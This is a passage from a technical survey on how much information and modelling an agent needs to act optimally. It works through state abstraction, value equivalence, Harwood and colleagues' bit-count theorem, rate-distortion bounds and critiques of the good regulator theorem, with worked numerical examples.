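Walsh and colleagues use a grid world to show how the lower rows differ. One action changes a colour and carries a larger penalty for some colours than others, but it is never worth taking. An agent that must preserve the value of every action has to track the colour because it affects this action's value, while an agent that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore the colour.

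For the agent with the lamp at b = 0.5, only the coarsest merger combines red and blue, because a blue lamp raises the value of the best action. Combining them is harmless here because, whatever mixture of colours the agent meets, its average reward is at least 1 on the left and at most 0.5 on the right.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example where the coarsest merger fails. In outline, an agent chooses between two doors and then presses one of two buttons. The left door gives no reward and leads to a room where either button gives 3. The right door gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room where the first button gives 0 and the second gives 1. The second button is optimal in both rooms, so the agent can press it without knowing which room it is in. But if the agent merges the rooms, it assigns them a single value w. The left door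 then seems to be worth w and the right door 1 + w, so the agent chooses the right door whatever w is. It gets a total reward of 2, when the left door would have given it 3.

Following an optimal policy can therefore require less information than finding one. Jong and Stone address this by letting the agent ignore a variable only within a temporary routine. The agent uses the full state to choose between routines and ordinary actions, so it can learn to avoid a routine that leaves out too much.

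Jong and Stone tested their method for finding irrelevant variables on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. The taxi can be in 25 positions, the passenger can be at one of four marked places or in the taxi, and there are four destinations, which makes 500 states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger gives a reward of 20. They ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each. They then applied a statistical test at each position to see whether a single action was best for every destination.

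While the passenger waited in the top left corner, the test found no evidence at any taxi position that the destination mattered for choosing an action. Once the passenger was aboard, the destination mattered everywhere except at four positions where moving north was always optimal. A distant destination lowers the expected reward even before the taxi picks up the passenger, so merging states without changing their values would require keeping the destination. Only merging states by their best action can leave it out at that stage.

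In practice, few states match exactly under any of these criteria. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies merging states that are only similar, and bounds how much an agent can lose by doing so. But tolerating small differences makes the best grouping harder to find. If the tolerance is 0.1, a state with reward 0.1 can merge with a state with reward 0 or one with reward 0.2, but the three can't all be merged because 0 and 0.2 differ by more than the tolerance. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proved that finding the smallest approximately equivalent process is NP-hard, like the covering problem for single decisions.

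Recent work applies these ideas to agents built on large language models. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent learns a small set of facts about its task, with the aim that states described by the same facts have similar rewards and transitions. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) judges a shortened description of the state by how well a given agent performs with it, not by whether it preserves rewards or transitions. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares states by their rewards and transitions but gives more weight to those that a policy visits often. This allows much larger groups of states, but the groups then depend on the policy.

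### Models that need only give the right values

An agent can also keep every state but use a model that is wrong about where its actions lead. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, worth 5, is wrong about every transition but gives the correct expected value.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planning methods commonly start with a guess v(s) at the value of each state and improve it with the *Bellman update*. For a policy π, the updated guess is

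(T v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the action that π selects in state s and S′ is the next state. Repeating the update leads to the policy's true value from any initial guess. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model.

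In the lamp example, suppose again that only position affects the reward. If the agent starts by guessing 0 for every state and always updates with the best action, its guesses are always the same for red and blue. For each of the eight combinations of state and action, its model must give the correct probability of ending up on the left. These eight probabilities are the four from the reduced model, repeated for each colour. The other 16 of the 24 free probabilities can take any values consistent with those eight. For example, the lamp in the model may stay blue when the agent crosses.

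Grimm and colleagues give a general bound on this freedom. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free probabilities remain. The policies here are always staying and always crossing, so m is 2. Every function of position is a combination of two functions, one that is 1 everywhere and one that is 1 only on the left, so k is also 2. The bound is then 4 × (8 − 4) = 16, which matches the direct count. A third independent function reduces the bound to 8, and a fourth reduces it to 0, leaving only the true model.

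If the reward is a constant c, every set of transition probabilities p gives the correct values. The value of a policy π must satisfy

v(s) = c + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

If the reward is always c, then v(s) = c/(1 − γ) solves the Bellman equation for every policy, because the transition probabilities sum to 1 and the right-hand side becomes c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ). The solution is unique when γ is less than 1, so every policy has this value in every state. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value is 10, even if the model is wrong about every transition. As long as the model has the correct reward, any transition probabilities work equally well for planning.

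Grimm and colleagues also tested whether an agent with limited capacity does better with a model fitted to values. They collected data by acting at random in small simulated tasks, such as moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. From the same data they fitted one model to predict transitions as accurately as possible and another to reproduce Bellman updates. They computed a policy from each model and measured how well it did in the original task over 30 runs. The value-equivalent models did better, especially when the models' capacity was smallest. A model with limited capacity that predicts transitions uses some of that capacity on details that don't affect value.

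Grimm and colleagues conjecture that several successful programs already used models of this kind by 2020, including MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari video games. They say this reading ignores many details of the programs.

### When the utility function changes

A model that leaves out what one utility function doesn't need may lead the agent to choose badly under another. Suppose the agent with the lamp has learned the value-equivalent model in which the lamp stays blue when it crosses. The error does no harm while only position affects the reward. If blue then becomes worth 2 per step, an agent on the right with a blue lamp will expect 2 + 9 × 3 = 29 from crossing and 20 from staying, so it will cross and get only 11. The reduced model with four probabilities does not contain this error, but the agent cannot use it to predict what happens to the lamp.

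Mathematical guarantees for simplified models can depend on the reward function in the same way. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) merges possibilities that an agent with limited resources cannot tell apart by observation, and bounds the resulting error in expected reward. The bound is useful if the reward depends on the observations. In a standard test problem, however, an agent must choose a door without seeing which one hides a tiger, and the penalty for a wrong choice is 100. The reward then depends on something the agent doesn't observe, and the bound is too loose to guarantee that the simplified model will work well, though it still might.

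One precaution is to plan for several utility functions from the start. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of related tasks and keep every variable that matters in at least one of them. They warn that a small sample, or an unusual new task, may still leave the agent without a variable it needs. Keeping more variables also reduces the benefit of leaving others out, and an agent that serves many goals may be able to leave out very little.

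## Measuring how much information optimal behaviour requires

Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer who knows an agent's reward function learns about the environment from the agent's optimal policy.

Their environment is a controlled Markov process with n states and m actions. The observer's prior belief is uniform over all possible transition probabilities, and the agent's reward depends only on the state. If at least two states have different rewards, learning the optimal deterministic policy gives the observer exactly

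n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits.

The environment has 12 free transition probabilities, two for each of the six pairs of state and action. Each is a real number, so specifying them exactly would take infinitely many bits. The observer learns from the 3 bits only which of eight equally large regions of possible environments contains the true one. With 100 states and four actions, an optimal policy provides 200 bits about 39,600 free probabilities.

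Writing down the policy also takes n log₂ m bits, because the policy is a table with n entries that each name one of m actions. Under the uniform prior, an optimal policy therefore contains as much information about the environment as its table can hold.

### The proof

We can check the theorem directly on the operator's machine, which gives a reward of 1 at each step when it works. The machine has two states and two actions, so the theorem gives 2 bits. Suppose that, under some policy, a working machine works at the next step with probability p and a broken one with probability q. Counting the present reward, a working machine is then always worth more than a broken one, by 1/(1 − γ(p − q)). So in each state the operator should choose the action more likely to leave the machine working at the next step. The observer learns from the optimal policy which action that is in each state. Under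 the uniform prior, the two actions are equally likely to be the better one in each state, independently of the other state, so the observer gains 1 bit from each state, or 2 bits in total.

With more states, the best action in one state can depend on what the agent will do in the others, so the general proof uses a different method.

Harwood and colleagues first show that every policy is optimal in the same share of environments. Given any two policies, they swap the transition probabilities of the two chosen actions in each state where the policies differ. The second policy then has the same effect in the altered environment as the first had in the original, and every other policy has a counterpart with the same value. So if the first policy was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it. The swap only rearranges the list of transition probabilities, so it preserves volume,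 and the two policies are optimal in equal volumes of environments.

They then show that ties are negligible. For discounted reward, the difference in value between two policies is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities, with a denominator that is never zero. This makes it *analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so it is enough to find one environment where the two policies have different values. To construct one, they take a state where the policies choose different actions. The first policy's action there leads with certainty to a state with the highest reward, and every other action, in every state, leads to all states with equal probability. The first policy then does better, because the highest reward is above the average. Only this step uses the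 assumption that the reward isn't constant.

If the space of environments has volume V, the entropy of the uniform distribution over it is log₂ V. There are mⁿ policies, each optimal in a region of volume V/mⁿ. Once the observer knows the optimal policy, the entropy is log₂(V/mⁿ) = log₂ V − n log₂ m, so it has fallen by n log₂ m.

The theorem also holds for average reward over unlimited time and for total reward over a fixed number of steps. If there is only one step, the agent must have some chance of starting in each state, since otherwise some of its choices could never matter.

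### The jump at constant reward

If the reward is constant, every policy is optimal, so learning that a particular policy is optimal provides 0 bits.

This figure applies to the agent's behaviour only if the agent breaks ties without using information about the environment. An indifferent operator who always leaves the machine alone, or who tosses a coin, reveals nothing about the machine. But if the operator happens to choose whichever action is more likely to keep the machine working, an observer who knows about this habit gains 2 bits from the policy, even though optimality requires none.

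Any variation in reward, however slight, raises the figure from 0 to n log₂ m. Rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 give the same number of bits as rewards of 0 and 1, because rescaling a utility function changes no choices. For any non-constant reward function g, constant c and positive ε, the reward c + εg has the same optimal policies as g. The information in those policies therefore stays the same as ε approaches zero, and drops to 0 only at ε = 0, where all policies are equally good. The theorem measures how much the observer learns from which policy is best, regardless of how much better it is than the others.

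The reward function still determines which facts about the environment the bits describe. Suppose an agent may start in any of three states, A, B and C, and acts once. If only A has a reward, an observer can learn from the agent's optimal policy which action is more likely to lead to A from each state. If only C has a reward, the observer learns which action is more likely to lead to C instead. Both policies provide 3 bits, but with three possible next states, the action more likely to reach A may or may not be the one more likely to reach C. If the agent acts over many steps, the observer learns which action has the higher expected discounted reward from each state.

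The result is also consistent with the case of the commuter who cared only about staying dry and could take the bus every day without a model. She was certain that the bus would keep her dry, and that certainty is knowledge about what her actions do. Under the uniform prior, any action might lead to any state, so no action is known to be safe.

### Other prior beliefs

Harwood and colleagues extend the result to every prior density that stays the same when one relabels the actions in any state. For example, the observer may believe that machines rarely break, so long as the observer has no opinion about which action is more likely to break them. Ties must still have probability zero. If the observer knows that both actions always have identical effects, the prior meets the relabelling condition, but the optimal policy provides no information.

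For other priors there is a simple formula. Apart from ties, the environment determines the optimal policy, so the information the observer gains equals the observer's initial uncertainty about which policy is optimal:

I = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all policies i,

where pᵢ is the prior probability that policy i is optimal. This is at most n log₂ m, and it reaches that maximum only if all the policies are equally likely to be optimal.

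Suppose that in each of three states the observer thinks one action is best with probability 0.9, independently of the other states. Each state then contributes 0.47 bits, and the total is about 1.4 bits instead of 3. If the same unknown fact determined the best action in all three states, the total would be 0.47 bits.

These are averages over the policies the observer might see. The expected action is best in all three states with probability 0.73, and learning this provides less than half a bit. The unexpected action is best in all three with probability 0.001, and learning this provides about 10 bits. Under the uniform prior, learning any policy provides the same number of bits.

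n log₂ m is the number of bits that someone who starts with no opinion about which actions are optimal would have to learn to identify the optimal policy. An engineer who already knows most of the optimal actions has less to learn but may build exactly the same agent, so the amount of information required depends on the builder's prior knowledge as well as on the agent.

### Restrictions on the agent and its reward

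The agent in the theorem sees the full state, has no memory, chooses deterministically and gets a reward that depends only on the state. Harwood and colleagues list relaxing these conditions as future work, but some consequences of doing so are easy to derive.

If the agent sees only k < n different observations, a policy without memory has k entries and can convey at most k log₂ m bits. An operator who can't tell whether the machine is working has only two such policies and can reveal at most 1 bit. An agent with memory may respond differently to different histories, so it could reveal more.

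For discounted reward with full observation, allowing memory or random choice makes no difference to an exactly optimal agent, because each state has only one best action, except in a negligible set of cases where actions tie. Memory can matter when the number of steps is fixed, because the best action may depend on how many steps remain. The theorem for that case compares only policies that don't depend on the time step.

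The result can fail completely when rewards depend on actions. Suppose opening the machine has a penalty of 10 each time and γ = 0.9. Future rewards for a working machine have a present value of at most 9, so the operator should never open it, whatever the transition probabilities are. The optimal policy then provides 0 bits, although the reward is not constant. The proof fails because swapping the effects of two actions no longer swaps their values when the actions have different penalties.

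### Allowing some regret

The jump disappears if the agent need not be exactly optimal. Suppose the rewards of any two states differ by at most ε. At step t, two policies can then differ by at most γᵗε in discounted reward, so their total values differ by at most

ε(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = εγ/(1 − γ).

If the agent is allowed a large enough regret, every policy is acceptable in every environment and the agent needs no model. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a regret of 0.09 is large enough. The policies' values may actually differ by less. In the earlier example, if the operator gets 0.01 at each step for a working machine, the best policy is worth about 0.078 when the machine starts out working and the worst about 0.031, so even the worst has a regret of less than 0.05.

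The tolerance has to be on the same scale as the rewards. Multiplying both by 100 changes nothing, but multiplying only the rewards may mean that an agent that didn't need a model now needs one.

Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a policy must contain if its value is within δ of the optimum. The calculation above shows that any general answer must depend on how much the rewards vary, as well as on n and m, because no information is needed once δ reaches εγ/(1 − γ).

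*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves results for agents that are only nearly optimal, may choose at random and may see only part of the state. These results assume low average regret over a family of goals, so they don't answer the question for a single reward function. But one step of the proof applies to any single choice. Suppose the better of two actions succeeds with probability u and the worse with probability v. If the agent chooses the worse action with probability w, it loses a fraction w(u − v)/u of the best achievable success probability.

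Suppose the agent must achieve at least 94 per cent of the best possible success rate. If its two actions succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it can choose the worse one at most 8 per cent of the time, so its choice is strong evidence about which is better. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it can always choose the worse one and still achieve more than 96 per cent of the best rate. A nearly optimal agent therefore needs information mainly about choices where a mistake would greatly reduce its success rate.

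### The value of information

One way to account for the stakes is to measure information by its worth to the agent. The *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus the expected utility of the best choice without learning it.

The walker's best choice without a forecast has an expected utility of 5. If they could learn for certain whether it will rain, their expected utility would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so perfect information is worth 2.

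Under a constant utility function, nothing the agent learns can increase its expected utility, so all information has a value of zero. The value approaches zero continuously as we scale the utilities down, because it shrinks in proportion to them. If we multiply the walker's utilities by 0.01, the value of perfect information falls from 2 to 0.02.

The value of a piece of information is a poor measure of its size in bits. The forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing to the walker, but a single bit identifying which of two levers gives a prize could be very valuable if the prize is large. Value is also measured in the agent's own utility, so comparing it between agents requires a common utility scale.

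### The least information for a given regret

*Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory concerned with compressing signals when some error is acceptable, relates the number of bits used to how much the resulting errors matter. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, apply it to choices without delayed consequences, building on earlier work by Russo and Van Roy. If the agent will accept an expected regret of at most D, then R(D) is the smallest amount of information about the environment that its action can contain while staying within that limit.

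R(0) is the information an agent needs to choose an optimal action, and R(D) never increases as D rises. R(D) is the minimum over all acceptable ways of choosing, so an agent with a constant utility function has R(0) = 0 no matter how it breaks ties.

For the casino with two equally likely levers, we can work out the whole function. If the right lever pays a prize b, an expected regret of D allows the gambler to pull the wrong lever with probability D/b. The least information is then

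R(D) = 1 − H(D/b), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

as long as D is at most b/2. Beyond that the gambler can choose at random, and R(D) is 0.

| prize | bits needed for no regret | bits needed for regret of at most 0.1 | value of learning which lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

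Exact optimality requires 1 bit of information for any prize above zero, as in the theorem of Harwood and colleagues. With a tolerance of 0.1, the requirement falls smoothly as the prize shrinks and reaches zero at a prize of 0.2, where the value of perfect information is also 0.1. In any single decision, the requirement reaches zero when the tolerance equals the value of perfect information, because that value is what the agent loses by choosing without information.

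The table also shows that the last improvements in performance require the most information. With a prize of 1, reducing the probability of a mistake from 0.5 to 0.4 takes only 0.03 bits, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 takes 0.47 bits.

To find a suitable way of choosing, Arumugam and Van Roy minimise the number of bits plus a weight β times the expected squared shortfall from the best reward. They use a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with some probability of each action in each environment and averages these over environments to get an overall probability q(a). It then sets the new probability of action a in environment e in proportion to

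q(a) exp(−β × squared shortfall of a in e),

and repeats both steps. If the gambler starts with equal probabilities, a prize of 1 and β = 2.2 give a 90 per cent chance of pulling the right lever. With a prize of 0.5 and the same β, the chance falls to 63 per cent. If the utility function is constant, all the shortfalls are zero. The new probabilities are then simply q(a) in every environment, so the action contains no information about the environment.

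A requirement of 0.53 bits per decision is an average over a long series of decisions, since nobody can send a fraction of a yes-or-no answer. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) considers an informant who observes the changing situation and sends binary messages to the decision-maker. The decision-maker can keep average regret below D if the informant sends more bits per decision, on average, than the rate-distortion function gives for D.

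### The information in a simplified model

An agent that plans computes its policy from a model, which may need to contain more information than the policy does. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) therefore let D be the acceptable error in the model, measured as the square of the largest difference between the model's Bellman updates and the true ones. At D = 0, the model must be exactly value equivalent to the environment, as in Grimm and colleagues' work.

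A policy computed from a model can't contain information about the environment that the model lacks, so the model must contain at least as many bits as the policy. Unless the reward is constant, the correct values vary continuously with the transition probabilities. Under the uniform prior, a model that always reproduces those values exactly therefore needs infinitely many bits, even though the optimal policy contains only n log₂ m bits.

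Arumugam and Van Roy then ask how accurate a model is worth learning. Their agent faces K episodes of H steps each, and they show that its total expected regret is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D.

Here Γ is an upper limit on the ratio of the agent's squared expected regret in an episode to the information it gains in that episode. The first term accounts for regret from learning the simplified model, and the second for regret from the simplification. Accepting a larger error reduces the first term and raises the second. The second term grows faster with the number of episodes, so under this bound a more accurate model becomes worthwhile if the agent will use it for longer. They assume that a limit Γ exists and leave the proof to later work.

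Their example is an agent that acts in N processes at once, where the rewards in the nth process are at most 1/n. They suggest that the agent can do well enough by learning about a small number of the processes with the largest rewards. Each later process matters little by itself, but whether the agent can ignore them all depends on their combined effect. Processes 101 to 1,000 could together offer up to 2.3 per step, more than twice the maximum from the first process.

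### An earlier bound from control theory

Harwood and colleagues treat a result by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd as a precursor to their own. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller can reduce uncertainty about the state of a system with a single action. An *open-loop* controller acts without observing the state, while a *closed-loop* controller observes it first. If X is the state before the action and C is the setting the controller chooses, then

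ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction the closed-loop controller achieves, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observation, and I(X; C) is the information the controller's setting contains about the state. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. If the controller acts without looking, neither action makes the state any more predictable. If it looks first, it can leave 0 alone and flip 1, so the system always ends in state 0. It then uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it gains 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. If it also had an action that reset either state to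 0, it could remove the full bit of uncertainty without looking.

Touchette and Lloyd later gave a simpler proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once a closed-loop controller has made its observation, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller that starts with a narrower range of possible states, so its action can't reduce the remaining entropy by more than the best open-loop action could. Averaging over the possible observations gives the bound.

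For this argument, ΔH_open must be the largest reduction from any initial distribution, including those that the controller may reach by observing. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four states. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1, and leaves 3 and 4 alone. The other sends states 3 and 4 to state 1, and moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Without observing the state, a controller can remove only half a bit with either action. But a controller that learns which pair contains the state can always bring the system to state 1, removing 2 bits with 1 bit of information. The bound still holds because the right action removes 1 bit once the pair is known, so ΔH_open is at least 1 bit.

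In chaotic systems, ΔH_open can be negative. If every available action doubles the range of states the system might be in, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

This bound concerns information about the system's present state and takes the effects of the actions as given. In the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, the agent always sees the present state, and the information is about what the actions do. The goals also differ. This bound concerns reducing entropy, and a controller that reliably brings a system to a disastrous state reduces entropy as much as one that reliably brings it to a good state. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to convex cost functions, which can distinguish between final states. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled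 Systems* (2012) describes an analogous result for the physical entropy of a system that a controller acts on repeatedly.

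## Checking the claim that every good regulator must be a model

Thirty years before Touchette and Lloyd, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) studied controllers that reduce entropy and drew a much stronger conclusion. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share the same structure. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who have since cited the result to support the idea that good control requires an internal model.

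The central argument of the 1970 paper is sound, but it uses "model" in a very weak sense. The commuter who cares only about staying dry seems to be a counterexample, since she does as well as possible by taking the bus every day, but her habit counts as a model in this sense.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the situation s, which is the state of a system, by taking an action a. Together, s and a determine the outcome z = ψ(s, a). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's flight is part of the situation, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

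Conant and Ashby mention that one could define success as reaching any of a set of good outcomes, such as hits. They instead say a regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it also applies to outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net.

Suppose a greenhouse heater has two settings, cold and mild nights are equally likely, and the regulator knows which kind of night it is. The settings produce these temperatures:

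| | high setting | low setting |
|---|---|---|
| cold night | 20° | 15° |
| mild night | 25° | 20° |

A regulator uses the high setting on cold nights. On mild nights it uses the low setting with probability 0.8 and the high setting with probability 0.2. Across all nights, the temperature is 20° with probability 0.9 and 25° with probability 0.1, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. If the regulator always uses the low setting on mild nights, the temperature is always 20° and the entropy is 0.

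The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that in some situation a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall probabilities of these outcomes, with p₁ at least as large as p₂. If the regulator shifts a probability Δ from the second action to the first, the entropy changes at the rate

log₂ [(p₂ − Δ)/(p₁ + Δ)],

which is negative for any positive Δ. This is a consequence of the *concavity* of entropy, which makes it fall when two probabilities with a fixed sum become more unequal. The original regulator therefore did not minimise entropy. In each situation, all the actions that an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome.

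An optimal regulator may still choose at random between such actions, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of two identical heaters to use. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, the regulator always takes the same action in a given situation, so its action is a function of the situation, a = h(s).

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". But the mapping may go only one way, while an isomorphism would also let an observer recover the situation from the action. They acknowledge that "isomorphism" seems to have as many possible definitions as "model", and that adjusting the definitions might make almost any such claim true.

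The proof also doesn't support the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title. Thobani points out that they show only that if a good regulator exists, some good regulator is a function of the situation. They accept that other regulators may be just as successful, but dismiss those as too complex. Thobani doubts that such a noise-free regulator is always simpler, since it may take more work to build than a noisy one.

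### Regulators that ignore the system

Suppose the system is the weather, the outcome is whether a lamp is on, and moving a switch up turns the lamp on in any weather. A regulator that always moves the switch up achieves an outcome entropy of 0. Its action is a function of the weather, because a function may give the same value for every input. But the regulator uses no information about the weather, and nobody could work out the weather from the position of the switch. The theorem is true of this regulator, even though the regulator is not a model of the weather in any ordinary sense.

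Thobani gives the example of a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The golfer can hold the putter at any angle from 60 to 120 degrees and might as well always use 63. A constant angle is a function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model the location or anything else. In both examples, the regulator needs no model because its fixed action is dominant.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, raises the opposite objection, that a regulator that simply copies the state of a complicated system also counts as a model of it. Conant and Ashby's proof gives the regulator the state as an input, so the regulator can copy it without working anything out.

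### Low entropy and high utility

As with Touchette and Lloyd's bound, low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose the greenhouse heater's only normal setting gives 18° on cold nights and 22° on mild ones, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the regulator jams the heater at full power, a safety switch holds the temperature at 50° every night. This reduces the entropy to 0 but kills the plants. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350° Fahrenheit (about 177° Celsius). Harwood treats low entropy as necessary or desirable for good regulation, but not sufficient.

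Thobani reports a possible defence from a reviewer, who suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought it hard to keep the outcome within a narrow range but easy to choose where that range should be. This defence works if the regulator can move the range freely. The regulator can't do that in the greenhouse with one normal setting, because the only perfectly predictable temperature is deadly.

Wentworth considers minimising entropy roughly equivalent to maximising expected utility. One way to attempt the conversion is to subtract a constant from all the utilities so that none is above zero, then attach random coin flips to each outcome. An outcome with utility −2 gets two fair coin flips, and an outcome with utility 0 gets none. Worse outcomes then contain more randomness. However, the total entropy of the outcome and its coin flips is

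H(Z) − E[u(Z)],

and the first term can change the choice. Suppose one action always gives a utility of −1.5, while another gives 0 or −2 with equal probability. The second action has the higher expected utility, −1. But its total entropy is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, compared with 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 bits for the first, so the entropy minimiser chooses the first. One can drop H(Z) by counting only the entropy of the coin flips once the outcome is known, but that quantity is just expected utility with its sign reversed. The coin flips also make the outcome partly random, and Conant and Ashby's proof requires the situation and the action to determine it.

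The good regulator theorem's conclusion is easy to reach for a utility maximiser that sees the situation, because the agent can pick one of the best actions for each situation and always take it. The argument is longer for an agent that minimises entropy, because the outcomes in different situations have to match each other.

### Acting on the posterior

Wentworth's first repair uses expected utility and lets the regulator see only an observation x instead of the situation itself. The observation determines a *posterior*, the probability p(s | x) of each situation given what the regulator observed. The regulator should choose the action that maximises

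Σ p(s | x) v(s, a), summed over all situations s.

The observation affects this sum only through the posterior, so two observations that lead to the same posterior have the same optimal actions. When actions tie, an optimal regulator could still respond differently to the two observations, but it would gain nothing by doing so. If it always responds the same way to observations that lead to the same posterior, its action is a function of its posterior.

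Suppose a gardener reads one of two equally reliable newspapers each morning. The probability of frost is 0.9 when either paper's forecast is "likely" and 0.6 when it is "possible". A frost destroys plants worth 10 unless she protects them. She should pay for protection if it costs less than 10 times the probability of frost. Her best choice may depend on the forecast, but not on which paper she read.

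She therefore behaves like someone who works out the probability of frost, forgets the newspaper and decides from the probability alone. Wentworth stresses that this doesn't show she calculates the probability; a lookup table would produce the same behaviour.

The theorem still holds if her utility function is constant, but she then satisfies it even if she never reads a newspaper. She can also ignore the newspapers if protection always costs 2, because she should buy it after either forecast.

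### When memory must contain the posterior

Wentworth's second repair adds a delay. The regulator receives an observation, stores something in memory and loses access to the observation. It then learns which task it faces and chooses an action based on its memory and the task.

Suppose the gardener throws the newspaper away and finds out only in the evening which kind of protection is available. It will be either covers, which cost 2 to buy, or a heater, which costs 8 to hire. Both protect the plants completely.

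| | covers for 2 | heater for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| frost has probability 0.6 | buy (lose 2 instead of 6) | don't hire (lose 6 instead of 8) |
| frost has probability 0.9 | buy (lose 2 instead of 9) | hire (lose 8 instead of 9) |

If covers are always available, she can forget the forecast. If the heater might be the only option, she must remember which of the two posteriors she had. With the two forecasts equally likely, this takes 1 bit. Also remembering which of two equally likely papers she had read would bring the total to 2 bits without improving her choices.

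If she remembers nothing, she has to use the average probability, 0.75. She then never hires the heater, and her expected loss on evenings when only the heater is available is 7.5. If she remembers the forecast, her expected loss on those evenings is (8 + 6)/2 = 7.

Wentworth generalises this to a theorem with four conditions:

1. The regulator maximises expected utility.
2. Some information arrives before the rest, and the regulator has to store it until it acts.
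3. The regulator stores as little information as it can while remaining optimal.
4. For any two observations with different posteriors, some later task calls for different actions.

Under these conditions, the memory contains exactly the posterior, meaning that it is the same after two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same. If two observations have the same posterior, the same plan for all the tasks is optimal after both, so storing any difference between them would be wasteful. If their posteriors differ, then by the fourth condition there is a task in which the regulator must act differently, which it can do only if its memory differs. Wentworth assumes a unique optimal policy to simplify the proof. If actions can tie, the fourth condition must require a task in which no single action is optimal under both posteriors.

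The third condition only rules out extra information. A gardener who kept the whole newspaper would choose equally well, and you could calculate the posterior from it, but she would not have stored the probability itself. The theorem also allows any encoding, so she could record the probability by writing down "0.9" or by putting a stone on the windowsill.

The fourth condition is demanding. With prices of 2 and 8, the gardener needs to know only whether the probability of frost is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8. If the price could be any number from 0 to 10, she would need to know the exact probability. For any two probabilities p and q, with p less than q, any price between 10p and 10q is worth paying if the probability is q but not if it is p.

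Even such a wide range of prices may not force her to store a separate probability for each situation when there are more than two. If hail would do the same damage as frost and the same protection prevents both, she can store only their combined probability, whatever the price. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes the general point that modelling the outcomes is enough to maximise expected utility, but an agent only needs to model the utility.

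If the gardener's utility function is constant, no pair of posteriors requires different actions, so the fourth condition fails. The theorem doesn't apply, and she can act optimally without any memory.

### Minimising entropy with imperfect observation

Wentworth was unsure whether his first repair also worked for entropy. An entropy minimiser can't choose its response to each observation separately, as a utility maximiser can, because the best response to one observation depends on the responses to the others. Suppose a regulator can guarantee either z₁ or z₂ after each of two equally likely observations. If it chooses the same outcome both times, the overall entropy is zero, but if it chooses z₁ after one observation and z₂ after the other, the overall entropy is 1 bit.

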